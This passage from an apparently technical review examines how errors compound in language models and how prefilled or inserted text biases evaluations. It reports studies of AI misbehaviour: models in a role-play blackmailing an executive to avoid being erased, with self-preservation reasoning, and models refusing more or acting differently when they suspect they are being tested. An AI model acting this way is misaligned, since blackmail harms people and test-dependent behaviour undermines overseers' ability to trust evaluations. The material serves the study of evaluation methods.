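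The older result still holds, because the chance of at least one disagreement cannot be greater than the expected number of disagreements. So $\rho \le T\varepsilon$, and $T\rho$ is again at most $T^2\varepsilon$. Foster and colleagues add a guarantee about $\rho$ itself. The logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models, fits the probability of each whole demonstration. With $n$ demonstrations, it brings $\rho$ down roughly in proportion to $1/n$, and the guarantee doesn't get worse for longer tasks. The limit on regret then grows linearly with the number of steps, or doesn't depend on it at all if the task has only a single overall score, such as whether a proof is correct.

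The guarantee requires that the learner's model can represent the expert exactly, that it uses the same parameters at every step (as transformers do), and that the expert is deterministic. Foster and colleagues tested the guarantee by training networks to imitate other networks of the same design. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, longer tasks did not noticeably increase regret. The results were less clear when transformers learned to close sequences of brackets, since longer sequences also make that task harder to represent.

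Human writers are not deterministic, and two of them will continue the same paragraph differently. Foster and colleagues prove that, for nondeterministic experts, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the task's length when every step is scored. This holds even for methods that can query the expert during training. Linear growth is possible if no single action makes much difference to the final result.

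Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study models that cannot represent the source of their training text exactly, which is the realistic case for text from the internet. They show that even when some version of the model comes close to the source over entire sequences, next-token training can produce a version whose error grows in proportion to length, where error is the squared distance between the model's and the source's distributions over whole texts. Any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has this problem in the worst case. A method exists that avoids it, but it takes too much computation to be practical. These results suggest that errors should compound less as models get better at representing their training text, but they describe the worst case and do not predict how much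 errors will compound in any particular model.

### A chain of steps with a constant error rate

Many discussions of long tasks use a much simpler model. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, it completes $t$ steps without a mistake with probability $p^t$. Setting this equal to a desired success rate $s$ gives

$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that is right on 99% of steps has even odds of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9% this rises to about 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this calculation to argue that small improvements in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible. It states that the calculation assumes a constant error rate, independent of earlier steps, and an agent that never corrects itself, so any mistake makes the whole task fail. The paper's experiments indicate that real models' accuracy is not constant and that they may correct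 mistakes.

This decline involves no exposure bias, though people often call it compounding error too. The agent is just as accurate at step 69 as at step 1, and it fails more often on long tasks only because they contain more opportunities to fail. Poor results on long tasks are therefore not evidence that a model's own mistakes cause further mistakes. To test whether they do, researchers have to vary the mistakes in the context while keeping the task the same.

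Each assumption can fail in either direction. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) criticize applying the formula to single tokens. They cite studies in which only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, while the rest become easier to predict as the text gets longer. Success should then decline more slowly than $p^t$. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite on repetitive tasks, where accuracy dropped sharply at lengths between about 10 and 300. The drop was steeper than independent errors would produce and occurred far short of the models' context limits.

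Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should then complete 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes. In 2026, Ord concluded that the failure rate probably declines during a task instead. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) replies that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show whether it does. Suppose half of a set of tasks have a 10% chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 1% chance. The average failure rate falls from 5.5% at the first step to about 2.2% after 20 steps because most of the remaining attempts are on the easier tasks, even though no individual task has become easier. Repeated runs of the same task are needed to distinguish this effect from a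 failure rate that declines within a task.

### Why the theory applies to prefills only in part

The derivation of $T^2\varepsilon$ multiplies the probability of a first mistake at each step by the number of mistakes that follow. An evaluator who inserts a mistake or a bad opening into a model's turn and counts the later mistakes measures only the second factor. This matters for interpreting experiments on self-conditioning, the tendency to make more mistakes after earlier ones.

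Exposure bias is also the reverse of the shift in many prefilled tests. It arises when a model trained on other people's text must continue its own. Developers still train chat models on other people's text first, but they usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and the training software rewards the good ones. Like MIXER, this gives the model practice in contexts it produced. A prefilled test may then give the model a turn written by a person or another model, a kind of context that reinforcement learning left out.

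Some early evidence suggests that such a model can do worse after text it did not generate. He et al. tested ScratchGAN, a text generator trained without teacher forcing, and in most of their measurements its errors were smaller after its own prefixes than after real ones. ScratchGAN was small and its text was worse overall than a conventionally trained model's, so this shows only that the shift can be reversed. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that chat-trained models are less certain after text they did not generate, which is consistent with a similar effect in modern models.

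The argument with the ratio $C$ applies to any two distributions of contexts, so it works in both directions. If no context is more than $C$ times as common in the test as in the model's own use, the measured rate of a behavior is at most $C$ times its rate in use. But if the test uses one fixed prefill that the model would hardly ever write, $C$ is so large that this limit is useless.

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound doesn't carry over to prefilled evaluations. It assumes that the model starts in familiar states and leaves them only through its own mistakes, which are rare if $\varepsilon$ is small. An evaluator can put the model in an unfamiliar context before it writes anything. As the model then adds its own text, it might return to its usual behavior, as He and colleagues' model did after shuffled words. How far it can recover probably depends on the test, since a model that writes several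 pages after one odd sentence has more opportunity to recover than one that writes a single reply after hundreds of messages it didn't write.

The theory also doesn't predict whether a prefill will make a model look better or worse. In imitation learning, any departure from the expert counts as a mistake. In a behavioral evaluation, the baseline is what the model would have done in its own contexts, and a strange prefix could raise or lower the rate of misbehavior relative to that baseline.

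Finally, off-policy text can still be familiar to a model. A base model, which has had only the first stage of training, has learned almost entirely from text written by people. A newspaper paragraph is off-policy for this model but close to its training data, so exposure bias would predict slightly better performance after that paragraph than after one the model wrote. The same paragraph in a chat model's turn may be much further from what that model learned to continue. An evaluator who uses one set of prefills to compare a base model with its chat version is therefore changing both the model and how familiar the inserted text is to it.

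## Experiments that plant mistakes in a model's earlier turns

The theory of compounding error mostly describes worst cases, so researchers need experiments to learn how much an earlier mistake harms a language model. They can't make a model err on demand, so most of them write mistakes into its earlier turns. These experiments are now the main evidence that errors compound in chat models, but they also rely on prefilled responses.

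### A running sum with a rewritten history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses a task in which every step is easy. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its value to a running total and replies with only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

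The models also became less accurate per turn as the conversation went on. This could be because the context was longer or because it contained their own mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones in the same format, controlled what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model changed the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong, so a planted mistake did not automatically make the next answer wrong.

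Both causes mattered. After an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, and it fell further as the share of planted mistakes rose. Larger models largely overcame the effect of length. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they still got worse as the researchers planted more mistakes. The researchers call this effect *self-conditioning* and suggest that it is related to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Wrong sums in the history act as examples, and larger models are better at following examples.

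Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write a chain of thought before each answer, did not self-condition: their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models aim for a correct answer instead of the most likely continuation, or that the models may work out each turn independently because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the history. The chains of thought support the second explanation, since they did not refer back to earlier answers. In a related test, the non-thinking model Gemma3 12B did better when the researchers kept only its most recent turns, although this also shortened the context.

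Asking Gemma3 models, which are non-thinking models, to reason step by step did not stop them from self-conditioning. They stopped reasoning when their earlier turns contained no reasoning, so the researchers had to generate a flawed chain of thought for those turns. Accuracy still fell as the share of mistakes rose. The Qwen3 thinking models, which had no flawed reasoning in their history, did not self-condition. This difference also fits the idea that removing the earlier reasoning helps, but the Gemma3 and Qwen3 thinking models differ in their training too.

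### A wrong number that the model carries forward

A planted error can also carry through a model's later turns without causing new mistakes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records with thinking turned off. For each record, the model wrote a line that included a count of the records so far, and its own answers stayed in the history. It never got the count wrong in 20 runs (8,000 steps). In a second experiment, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's lines, at step 100 or later. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps after the change.

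The running-sum experiment's scoring would count those later steps as correct, because the model added one each time. Serval compared them with the true count and marked them all wrong. The same behavior can therefore give an accuracy of 100% or 0%, depending on whether the evaluator counts new mistakes or wrong results. Serval also notes that the task instructions told the model to carry the previous value forward. The model may have treated its last line as authoritative or simply continued a pattern.

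When Serval stated the correct count before each later message, the model returned to that count within two steps in every run, so the planted value had not damaged the model's ability to count.

Harmless text outside the model's turn could also disrupt the count. When Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. On one of the two machines used, 63% of all lines had a wrong count. The model made these mistakes itself, and they often persisted too. In a shorter version with 200 records, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs. After a single reminder following the first mistake, it stayed correct to the end in only four of those 15.

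Serval's planted errors therefore lasted about as long as its natural ones. But the irrelevant text continued throughout the runs with natural errors, so it could have caused new errors. The experiment also covers only one small model and one artificial task.

### Repeating a wrong answer

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave models wrong answers that the models could copy. In their multiple-choice tests, the user asks a question and the model's turn contains a randomly chosen wrong option. In the main comparison, this exchange repeats up to five times without any feedback from the user, who then asks the same question again. The researchers measured the average accuracy of three models, each with two to four billion parameters, on six tests of logical and social reasoning.

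| Model | No planted mistake | One planted mistake | Five planted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 59% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58% | 48% | 38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41% | 24% | 16% |

Nam and colleagues report that models lost 10% to 42% of their original accuracy after one mistake and 24% to 62% after five. In absolute terms, the drops were 6 to 17 percentage points after one mistake and 16 to 25 after five. Gemma-2-2B, which started with the lowest score, had the largest relative drops.

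The effect also varied widely between tests, which the averages don't show. On MotiveBench, where a model must answer three related questions correctly to get any credit, Gemma-2-2B fell from 38% to 0.3% after one planted mistake. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-4B lost less than two points after five planted mistakes.

Much of the drop in accuracy came from models copying the planted wrong answer. The researchers gave seven small models graduate-level science questions with four options and checked how many of their wrong answers matched the planted one. A third would match by chance, because the planted answer was drawn at random from the three wrong options. The actual share ranged across models from 45% to 87% after two planted mistakes, from 65% to 94% after five, and from 75% to 99% after ten. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on these questions fell from 41% to 15% after five mistakes,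 below the 25% expected from guessing.

Copying explains the running-sum result less easily, because each turn requires a new total and an earlier total is rarely correct. In that experiment, the models seem to have become less reliable at an operation they could perform. The two papers may therefore measure different effects, though both find that more planted mistakes lead to lower accuracy.

Nam and colleagues were surprised that models copied answers they were unlikely to have chosen themselves. This matters when someone else can write the model's turns. But the transcripts are unlike most conversations, since few people ask the same question six times and ignore every answer. The 62% drop is therefore not an estimate of how much accuracy a model loses in normal use.

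### The same mistake in the user's turn

A model may respond to an error differently depending on whose turn it is in. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing identical errors in the model's turn or the user's. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the evaluator starts the model's answer with "The answer is 3." In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. Tsui also used math solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted errors, and solutions with real errors by other models.

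Tsui tested 14 open-weight models that were not trained to reason before answering. On math word problems, they reached the correct answer 88% of the time when the error was in the user's turn, but only 18% when it was in their own. Tsui calls this gap the *self-correction blind spot* and defines it as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after the error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy after the error in the user's turn}}$$

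The blind spot for these two averages is about 79%. Across all models and the three sets of problems, the mean was 64.5%. This means that models correct errors in their own turns about a third as often as they correct errors in the user's turn, not that they leave 64.5% of errors uncorrected.

The models were often capable of correcting the error. When Tsui added "Wait" after it, the blind spot shrank by 89% on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, in which the usual example responses rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

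However, the two versions differ in more than who made the mistake. When the error is in the model's turn, the model continues an answer that may already look finished, whereas when it is in the user's turn, the model starts a new reply and has an obvious opportunity to disagree. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

Nam and colleagues' experiment suggests that starting a new turn could matter a lot. Their models always started a new turn, and a wrong answer suggested by the user lowered accuracy more than one planted mistake in the model's own turn. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 28% accuracy after the user's suggestion and 48% after the planted mistake. The questions and wording differed from Tsui's, so this is weak evidence about the cause. But evaluators should not assume that models are always influenced more by their own turns than by the user's,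 or that an error in a half-finished answer has the same effect as one in a completed turn.

### Whether natural mistakes have the same effect

The running-sum experiment is the leading evidence that modern models' mistakes compound, and it depends on off-policy prefills. The planted answers have the same format as the model's own, a number in the same tags, but the rate of wrong answers can be very different. A model that makes independent mistakes on 1% of turns would produce a history with at least 50 wrong answers out of 100 about once in $10^{71}$ runs. A weak model would almost never produce the entirely correct history used as the baseline.

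The kind of mistake may matter too. If a model misreads one value as 36 instead of 46, its later totals will all be 10 too low, but the differences between them will still be correct. If the researchers instead planted unrelated random numbers, the totals would jump around, and a model could infer that the expected answers have nothing to do with the words. The paper does not specify how the researchers chose the wrong values. The experiment shows that some histories with mistakes reduce accuracy, but not that a model's own mistakes would reduce it as much.

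In an appendix, the researchers looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They checked annotated records of failed agent runs for descriptions of agents that repeated earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online store, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. The researchers acknowledge that judging which steps are correct in such tasks is subjective. The records also can't establish that earlier mistakes caused later ones, because an agent that doesn't understand a task will repeat the same mistake even if its earlier attempt has no influence on it.

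Models can also find their own mistakes much harder to recognize than planted ones. Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them in the user's turn. The models corrected 4% to 11% of them. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65% of the planted errors in math word problems under the same conditions, but about 10% of its own errors in a separate collection of math problems. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the collection left out errors that a model had already corrected. Tsui warns that the 64.5% blind spot depends on the experiment's design and does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

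*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) measured the effect of natural histories. Models received 48 math problems, with the details of each spread over several messages. In one condition the model saw its own earlier replies, and in the other it saw only the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini solved 69% of the problems with its replies and 90% without them. Mistral-7B solved 6% with its replies and 35% without them. Llama-4 Scout also did worse with its replies, but the difference was not statistically significant.

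A model's own text can therefore reduce its accuracy without any planted mistakes. The harmful replies were sometimes correct. Mistral-7B had correctly replied that it needed more information, and it tended to repeat that reply after receiving the last detail. Removing the replies also shortened the context, so Şenol does not attribute the whole difference to what the replies contained.

The prompt can determine whether a model's earlier answers harm its later ones. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) had nine models play a controller, with either their own earlier messages or a real controller's in the history. With simple prompts, the two histories gave indistinguishable results. With one overly detailed prompt, models that saw their own messages got worse within ten turns and did not recover. Correct histories also led to errors. After seeing the real controller mention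 wind and air pressure, the models mentioned such data too, but invented the values.

Natural transcripts also contain corrections, which most planted histories leave out. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered from an average of 72% of their errors in successful runs and 38% in failed ones. After recovering from one error, they recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 48% of later errors of a different type. They may have learned from the first recovery, or some types of error may be easier to fix. Either way, a history with mistakes but no corrections may make an agent look less able to recover than it is.

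### Reasoning before the answer

Tsui's results support the finding that thinking reduces the effect of planted errors. After an error in its own turn, Qwen3-14B reached the correct answer 84% of the time with thinking on and 12% of the time with thinking off. Adding "Wait" with thinking off raised the rate from 12% to 87%, so the model may mainly have needed a prompt to reconsider.

But Nam and colleagues found that thinking does not always help. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 2,048 thinking tokens on 43 problems about shapes, and its accuracy fell from 65% to 38% after two planted wrong answers. For problems that the model sometimes got wrong, the researchers planted its own most common wrong answer, so at least some of these mistakes were plausible for it. The difference may arise because a thinking model can easily recalculate a running sum but may be less able to confirm that an earlier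 answer to a hard geometry problem is wrong.

Evaluators should therefore test a model with the same reasoning settings people use. If an evaluator turns thinking off to make a prefill work, the model may follow a planted mistake it would otherwise have corrected. The result is valid for the non-thinking mode, but it can greatly underestimate what the model can do with thinking on.

Replayed histories also make it harder to tell why an agent fails. Suppose an evaluator gives a bookkeeping agent the first half of another model's session, which contains a wrong balance. The agent might do every later calculation correctly and still finish with the wrong total. Evaluators can separate inherited errors from new ones by scoring each step twice, once against the true balance and once against the balance the agent was given.

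## Experiments that compare inserted reasoning with resampled reasoning

Researchers also edit a model's chain of thought to test whether a step in it affects the answer. If the answer stays the same, the step may not have mattered, or the model may have ignored or corrected a sentence that didn't fit the rest of its reasoning. Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing inserted sentences with sentences the model writes itself at the same point.

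### Early edits to the chain of thought

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model reasoned for about four sentences and then answered. In one test, the researchers cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer. In another, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version, let the model continue reasoning from there, and then asked for the answer. A model without chat training generated the mistakes from a few examples, and at least 80% were plausible.

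One question required calculating 24% of 30%, and the model had correctly calculated 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model got 6%. The options didn't include 6%, and the model chose 4.67%.

The effect of mistakes varied widely between tasks. Inserting a mistake changed the answer about half the time on algebra problems and about 7% of the time on easy science questions, averaged over the positions of the mistake. Lanham and colleagues treated an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had settled on that answer before it finished reasoning. But a model that notices a mistake and fixes it will also keep its answer.

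The test can also overstate the influence of a mistake. After the edit, the model writes the rest of its reasoning again, and it might have reached a different answer even without the mistake. A fairer baseline is a set of continuations from the same point with no edit.

### Inserting doubts into a plan for blackmail

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling to provide this baseline in *Thought Branches*. In their main scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI agent that handles email for a consulting firm. The emails reveal that the firm will erase Alex in seven minutes and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge, is having an affair. In some runs, the model threatens to expose the affair unless Johnson cancels the plan.

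The researchers used four open-weight reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, a version of Llama called Nemotron Ultra, and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. For each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail. They cut each chain before each of its sentences and generated 100 continuations from each cut. If blackmail is much less common in these continuations than in continuations that keep the sentence, the sentence probably contributed to it.

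This can give a very different result from checking which sentences appear before which decisions. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates. When it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no," it rejected the candidate 99% of the time. But the sentence had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

For the insertion experiment, Macar and colleagues added sentences that might deter the model from blackmail. These expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, considered consequences, suggested alternatives, called for a pause or questioned the current approach. The researchers wrote some of the off-policy sentences themselves and took others from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the on-policy version, they had the model generate a batch of possible next sentences at the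 chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning, which they judged by comparing sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning). They did this at the five positions in each chain of thought where the original sentence had mattered most.

The off-policy insertions mostly had effects near zero. The resampled sentences had larger effects and more often reduced the harmful behavior. The largest reduction was 100%, for some kinds of sentence. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions and in a second scenario about whistleblowing. The blackmail analysis used only chains that had originally led to blackmail, so it does not estimate how much such doubts would reduce blackmail across all of a model's sessions.

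The researchers also checked whether each inserted sentence changed the reasoning immediately after it. They compared the 128 characters before the insertion with the 128 after it, and judged whether the model had ignored the sentence, acknowledged it without changing its plan, or changed its plan.

| Source of the sentence | No effect: blackmail | No effect: whistleblowing | Acknowledged: blackmail | Acknowledged: whistleblowing | Plan shift: blackmail | Plan shift: whistleblowing |
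|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% | 64.2% | 70.5% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 10.7% | 7.5% | 64.7% | 78.5% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 10.3% | 4.5% | 62.0% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 7.1% | 21.1% | 5.5% | 67.4% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, models ignored the off-policy sentences more than twice as often as the resampled ones. Most of that difference arose because models more often acknowledged the resampled sentences but continued with their plans. Plan shifts were only three to five percentage points more common after resampled sentences, too small a difference to explain the much larger gap in blackmail rates.

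One reason may be that a plan can shift in any direction. In one example, the model was considering Johnson's passcode when the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The model then turned to the affair as a way to have Johnson removed. This counts as a plan shift, even though the shift brought the model closer to the behavior that the sentence was supposed to prevent.

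### Why resampled sentences had larger effects

Macar and colleagues conclude that off-policy edits can understate or distort the influence of reasoning, because the edits put the model in an unfamiliar context and lead it to correct the text. The results support the warning about small effects, but the difference has several possible explanations.

An unfamiliar style is unlikely to be the main reason inserted sentences have smaller effects than resampled ones. Sentences from the model's other runs were in its own style, but in the blackmail scenario it ignored them slightly more often than handwritten ones. Low probability doesn't fully explain the difference either. In another test, an AI agent that could see the model's token probabilities chose the sentences to insert, and these still had smaller effects than resampled sentences, perhaps because a probable sentence can be too general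 to change anything.

The resampled sentences may have worked better because they were more specific. In one chain, the model speculated that Johnson's girlfriend might have his passcode. The resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative," gave a reason to reject that idea, and the model dropped it and considered writing to the board. In a similar chain, the model ignored the handwritten equivalent, "Actually, I'm not sure about this," which expressed doubt without giving a reason to reject a particular idea.

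The embeddings also let through sentences with quite different meanings. In the "consequences" group, one resampled sentence was "Is there an action required for that?", about a routine news email, while the handwritten one asked about "the potential consequences of this action." So the experiment did not compare the same message from different sources. Researchers could do that by asking judges who don't know the source to rate each sentence for meaning and specificity, and then comparing sentences with equal ratings.

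Another possible problem is that the filter selects cases in which the model was already turning away from blackmail. This can't happen at a single point in a chain, because what the model writes next depends only on the tokens before it, not on how many candidates the researchers rejected.

But the filter can exclude some points in a chain. A model that has just mentioned company policy might readily write "But is that ethical?", whereas one halfway through composing a threat might not write it in a hundred attempts. If the second point is missing only from the resampled condition, the resampled sentences will look more effective than the handwritten ones. Researchers can avoid this by using only points where every source provides a suitable sentence.

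The advantage of resampled sentences was less clear in mathematics. On problems from the MATH dataset, resampled sentences had no immediate effect 32.3% of the time, compared with 9.2% for handwritten sentences and 22% to 25% for the other two sources. Handwritten sentences also caused more plan shifts than resampled ones (64.7% against 55.1%). However, resampled sentences had the highest average on a separate 0-to-5 scale of local effects, at 3.84 compared with about 3.5 for the others.

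Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. "Wait, let me check that" makes sense after almost any calculation. Tsui's finding that "Wait" often led models to correct planted errors fits this explanation. A sentence the model was about to write anyway may also lead smoothly into the next step, so a judge would see no change of plan.

Longer passages of off-policy reasoning can strongly influence a model's answer. In another experiment, the researchers gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favored it. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then inserted the opening sentences of that chain into the model's reasoning on the same question without the hint. The more sentences they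 inserted, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The inserted text was off-policy without the hint, but it was coherent and relevant to the question. Half an argument is likely to have much more effect than a few words of vague doubt in a long plan. Wrong answers planted in earlier turns also had a strong effect, and models often copied them. Evaluators therefore can't assume that off-policy text always has too little effect.

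### When a deleted idea comes back

Deleting a sentence has its own problem, because the model may write the same idea again. Suppose an idea raises the chance of blackmail from 20% to 80%. A researcher deletes it, but the model restores it in 90% of the continuations. The rate after the deletion is then

$$0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 74\%$$

The deletion seems to lower the blackmail rate by six points, but the idea accounts for 60. In general, if the idea returns with probability $r$ and is just as influential when it does, a single deletion captures only a fraction $1-r$ of its effect.

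Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's *resilience*, the number of times they have to remove it before its content stops reappearing. They cut the chain before the sentence and let the model continue. If a later sentence is similar enough to the original, they cut again before that sentence, and repeat until nothing similar appears or they reach a set limit. The threshold for "similar enough" is the median similarity between sentences. To estimate the effect of the sentence's content, they compare the outcomes of chains that contain the original sentence with those of continuations in which that content never returned.

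They used this method to study whether self-preservation motivates the blackmail. The models often wrote sentences such as "My primary goal is survival," which a reader could easily take as the motive. In all four models, these sentences had the lowest resilience of any type and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Removing them had almost no effect on the outcome, while removing sentences that formed a plan had more. Deleting a sentence only once had made all types seem about equally important.

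However, this method has a selection problem that the insertion experiment avoids. It keeps only the continuations in which the idea appears nowhere after the cut. A model can hardly send a blackmail email without writing something that resembles a plan for it, so continuations without a plan will rarely end in blackmail, whatever the reason the plan is absent. Part of the large effect of planning sentences therefore comes from how the continuations are selected.

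The self-preservation result is more convincing because inserting sentences about self-preservation, whether resampled or not, also had little effect. Macar and colleagues still treat it as only suggestive, since a model's internal processing can differ from what it writes.

### Adding and removing statements about being tested

The same methods can show whether a model behaves differently because it has written that it may be in a test. Models that mention a test often refuse a larger share of harmful requests, so a safety evaluation could overstate how safely the model behaves in ordinary use. But a model may refuse the prompts that look most like tests even if it doesn't mention a test, so researchers have to change the statement about being tested while keeping the prompt the same.

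*Verbalized eval awareness inflates measured safety* (Aranguri and Bloom, 2026) compares inserted reasoning with resampled reasoning. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) describes and adapts two of its methods. The first inserts a statement about testing into reasoning that did not contain one, which is an off-policy edit. The second takes reasoning in which the model made such a statement itself and generates continuations from just before and just after the statement. This comparison is on-policy because the model wrote all the text. Aranguri and Bloom concluded from it that the statement itself changed how often Kimi K2.5 complied with harmful requests.

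Zhuang and Aranguri applied both methods to Qwen3-32B, using requests from the safety test FORTRESS on which the model often mentioned being tested. For the insertions, they took one chain of thought that didn't mention being tested for each of 52 requests, cut it at a random sentence boundary, and added a statement. They generated 50 continuations for each combination of request and statement.

The refusal rate varied with the wording of the inserted statement. The model refused in 42% of the original responses and in 58.7% after "Wait, the user might be testing me." The rate was 48.8% when the statement was about the model's "ability to follow complex instructions" and 70.7% when it was about its "ability to refuse." The researchers didn't compare these insertions with a neutral sentence, so some of the increase over 42% could come from the interruption. The 22-point difference between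 the last two statements is better evidence that wording affects refusals, although "ability to refuse" also directly suggests refusing.

Most of the inserted phrases were common in Qwen's own reasoning, so they resemble the sentences taken from a different run in the blackmail experiment. The phrases had much clearer effects than those sentences, perhaps because they told the model something about what the user wanted. The effects still apply to reasoning in which the model had not mentioned a test. An evaluator could check how natural an insertion is at a given point by using Aranguri's method, which computes the probability that a model would write a particular statement about testing there.

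The removal experiment gave a different result. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut off the reasoning just before a statement about testing, Qwen wrote another such statement in about two thirds of the continuations, more than half the time in the first sentence. They concluded that whether the model talked about a test depended more on the prompt and earlier reasoning than on the statement itself.

They decided against drawing causal conclusions from this experiment because, as with the resilience measure, there was a selection problem: the continuations that never returned to the subject could differ from the rest in other ways. For example, when they cut the reasoning before a statement about testing the model's abilities, Qwen refused 54.0% of the time if it mentioned a test again and 32.9% if it didn't.

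Comparing all the continuations, without sorting them by what came later, avoids that problem. Qwen refused 45.5% of the time after a statement about testing its abilities and 45.7% when the cut came before the statement. For statements about testing its safety, the rates were 74.6% and 73.5%. The original statements made almost no difference overall, mostly because the model so often replaced them. If a replacement has the same effect as the original, the 1.1-point difference for safety statements implies a true effect of about four points. This is much smaller than the differences between the inserted statements, so the insertions may show how a statement about testing can affect Qwen without showing how such statements normally affect it.

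Other experiments of this kind had conflicting results. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Knecht and colleagues tested eight models and compared each insertion with an unrelated remark at the same position. Statements about testing made almost no difference when inserted a third of the way through the reasoning, but increased noncommittal answers to political questions by about 11 points when inserted at the very start. Models may have largely settled on an answer by the later position.

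The choice of model also matters. Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect that Knecht and colleagues found on harmful requests. Zhuang and Aranguri mainly studied the same model, so their results may not generalize well to other models, though they saw a similar pattern with insertions in OLMo-3-32B.

A test can still influence a model's behavior after every mention of it is removed from the reasoning, even when all the text is on-policy. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often when a prompt looked like an evaluation. They then resampled the reasoning of one of these, a Nemotron model, until they could detect no mention of being evaluated. The model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in evaluations than in ordinary use. In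 a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the remaining gap was 65.3 points.

The prompt still contains the clues that suggest a test, and a model can respond to them without mentioning them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that activations in six open-weight models distinguished test questions from real users' messages better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign that it recognized a test, and the activations poorly predicted which ones did. An evaluator who resamples until the model stops mentioning a test may therefore still be measuring how the model behaves when it recognizes one.

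## Experiments on whether models recognize inserted text

Text that a model would not have written is another clue that someone has arranged the conversation. A model with prefill awareness, the ability to tell such text from its own, might therefore behave differently than it would in ordinary use. In experiments from 2026, some models could often identify inserted text when a researcher asked about it, but they almost never raised the subject themselves. Many of the clues they used had little to do with who wrote the text.

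### Why a refusal is weak evidence

In one test by Wang and colleagues, a conversation included an earlier turn in which the model cheerfully admitted to identity theft and other fraud. Claude Opus 4.5 refused to continue and wrote that the responses attributed to it were "not things I would actually say."

A refusal after a harmful prefill can't show that the model noticed an insertion, even when it looks like recognition. A model trained to refuse fraud would probably refuse no matter who wrote the earlier turn. Opus may also have inferred from its trained character that it would not boast about crimes. Compliance can't show that a model missed the insertion, because it could recognize the text as foreign and continue anyway.

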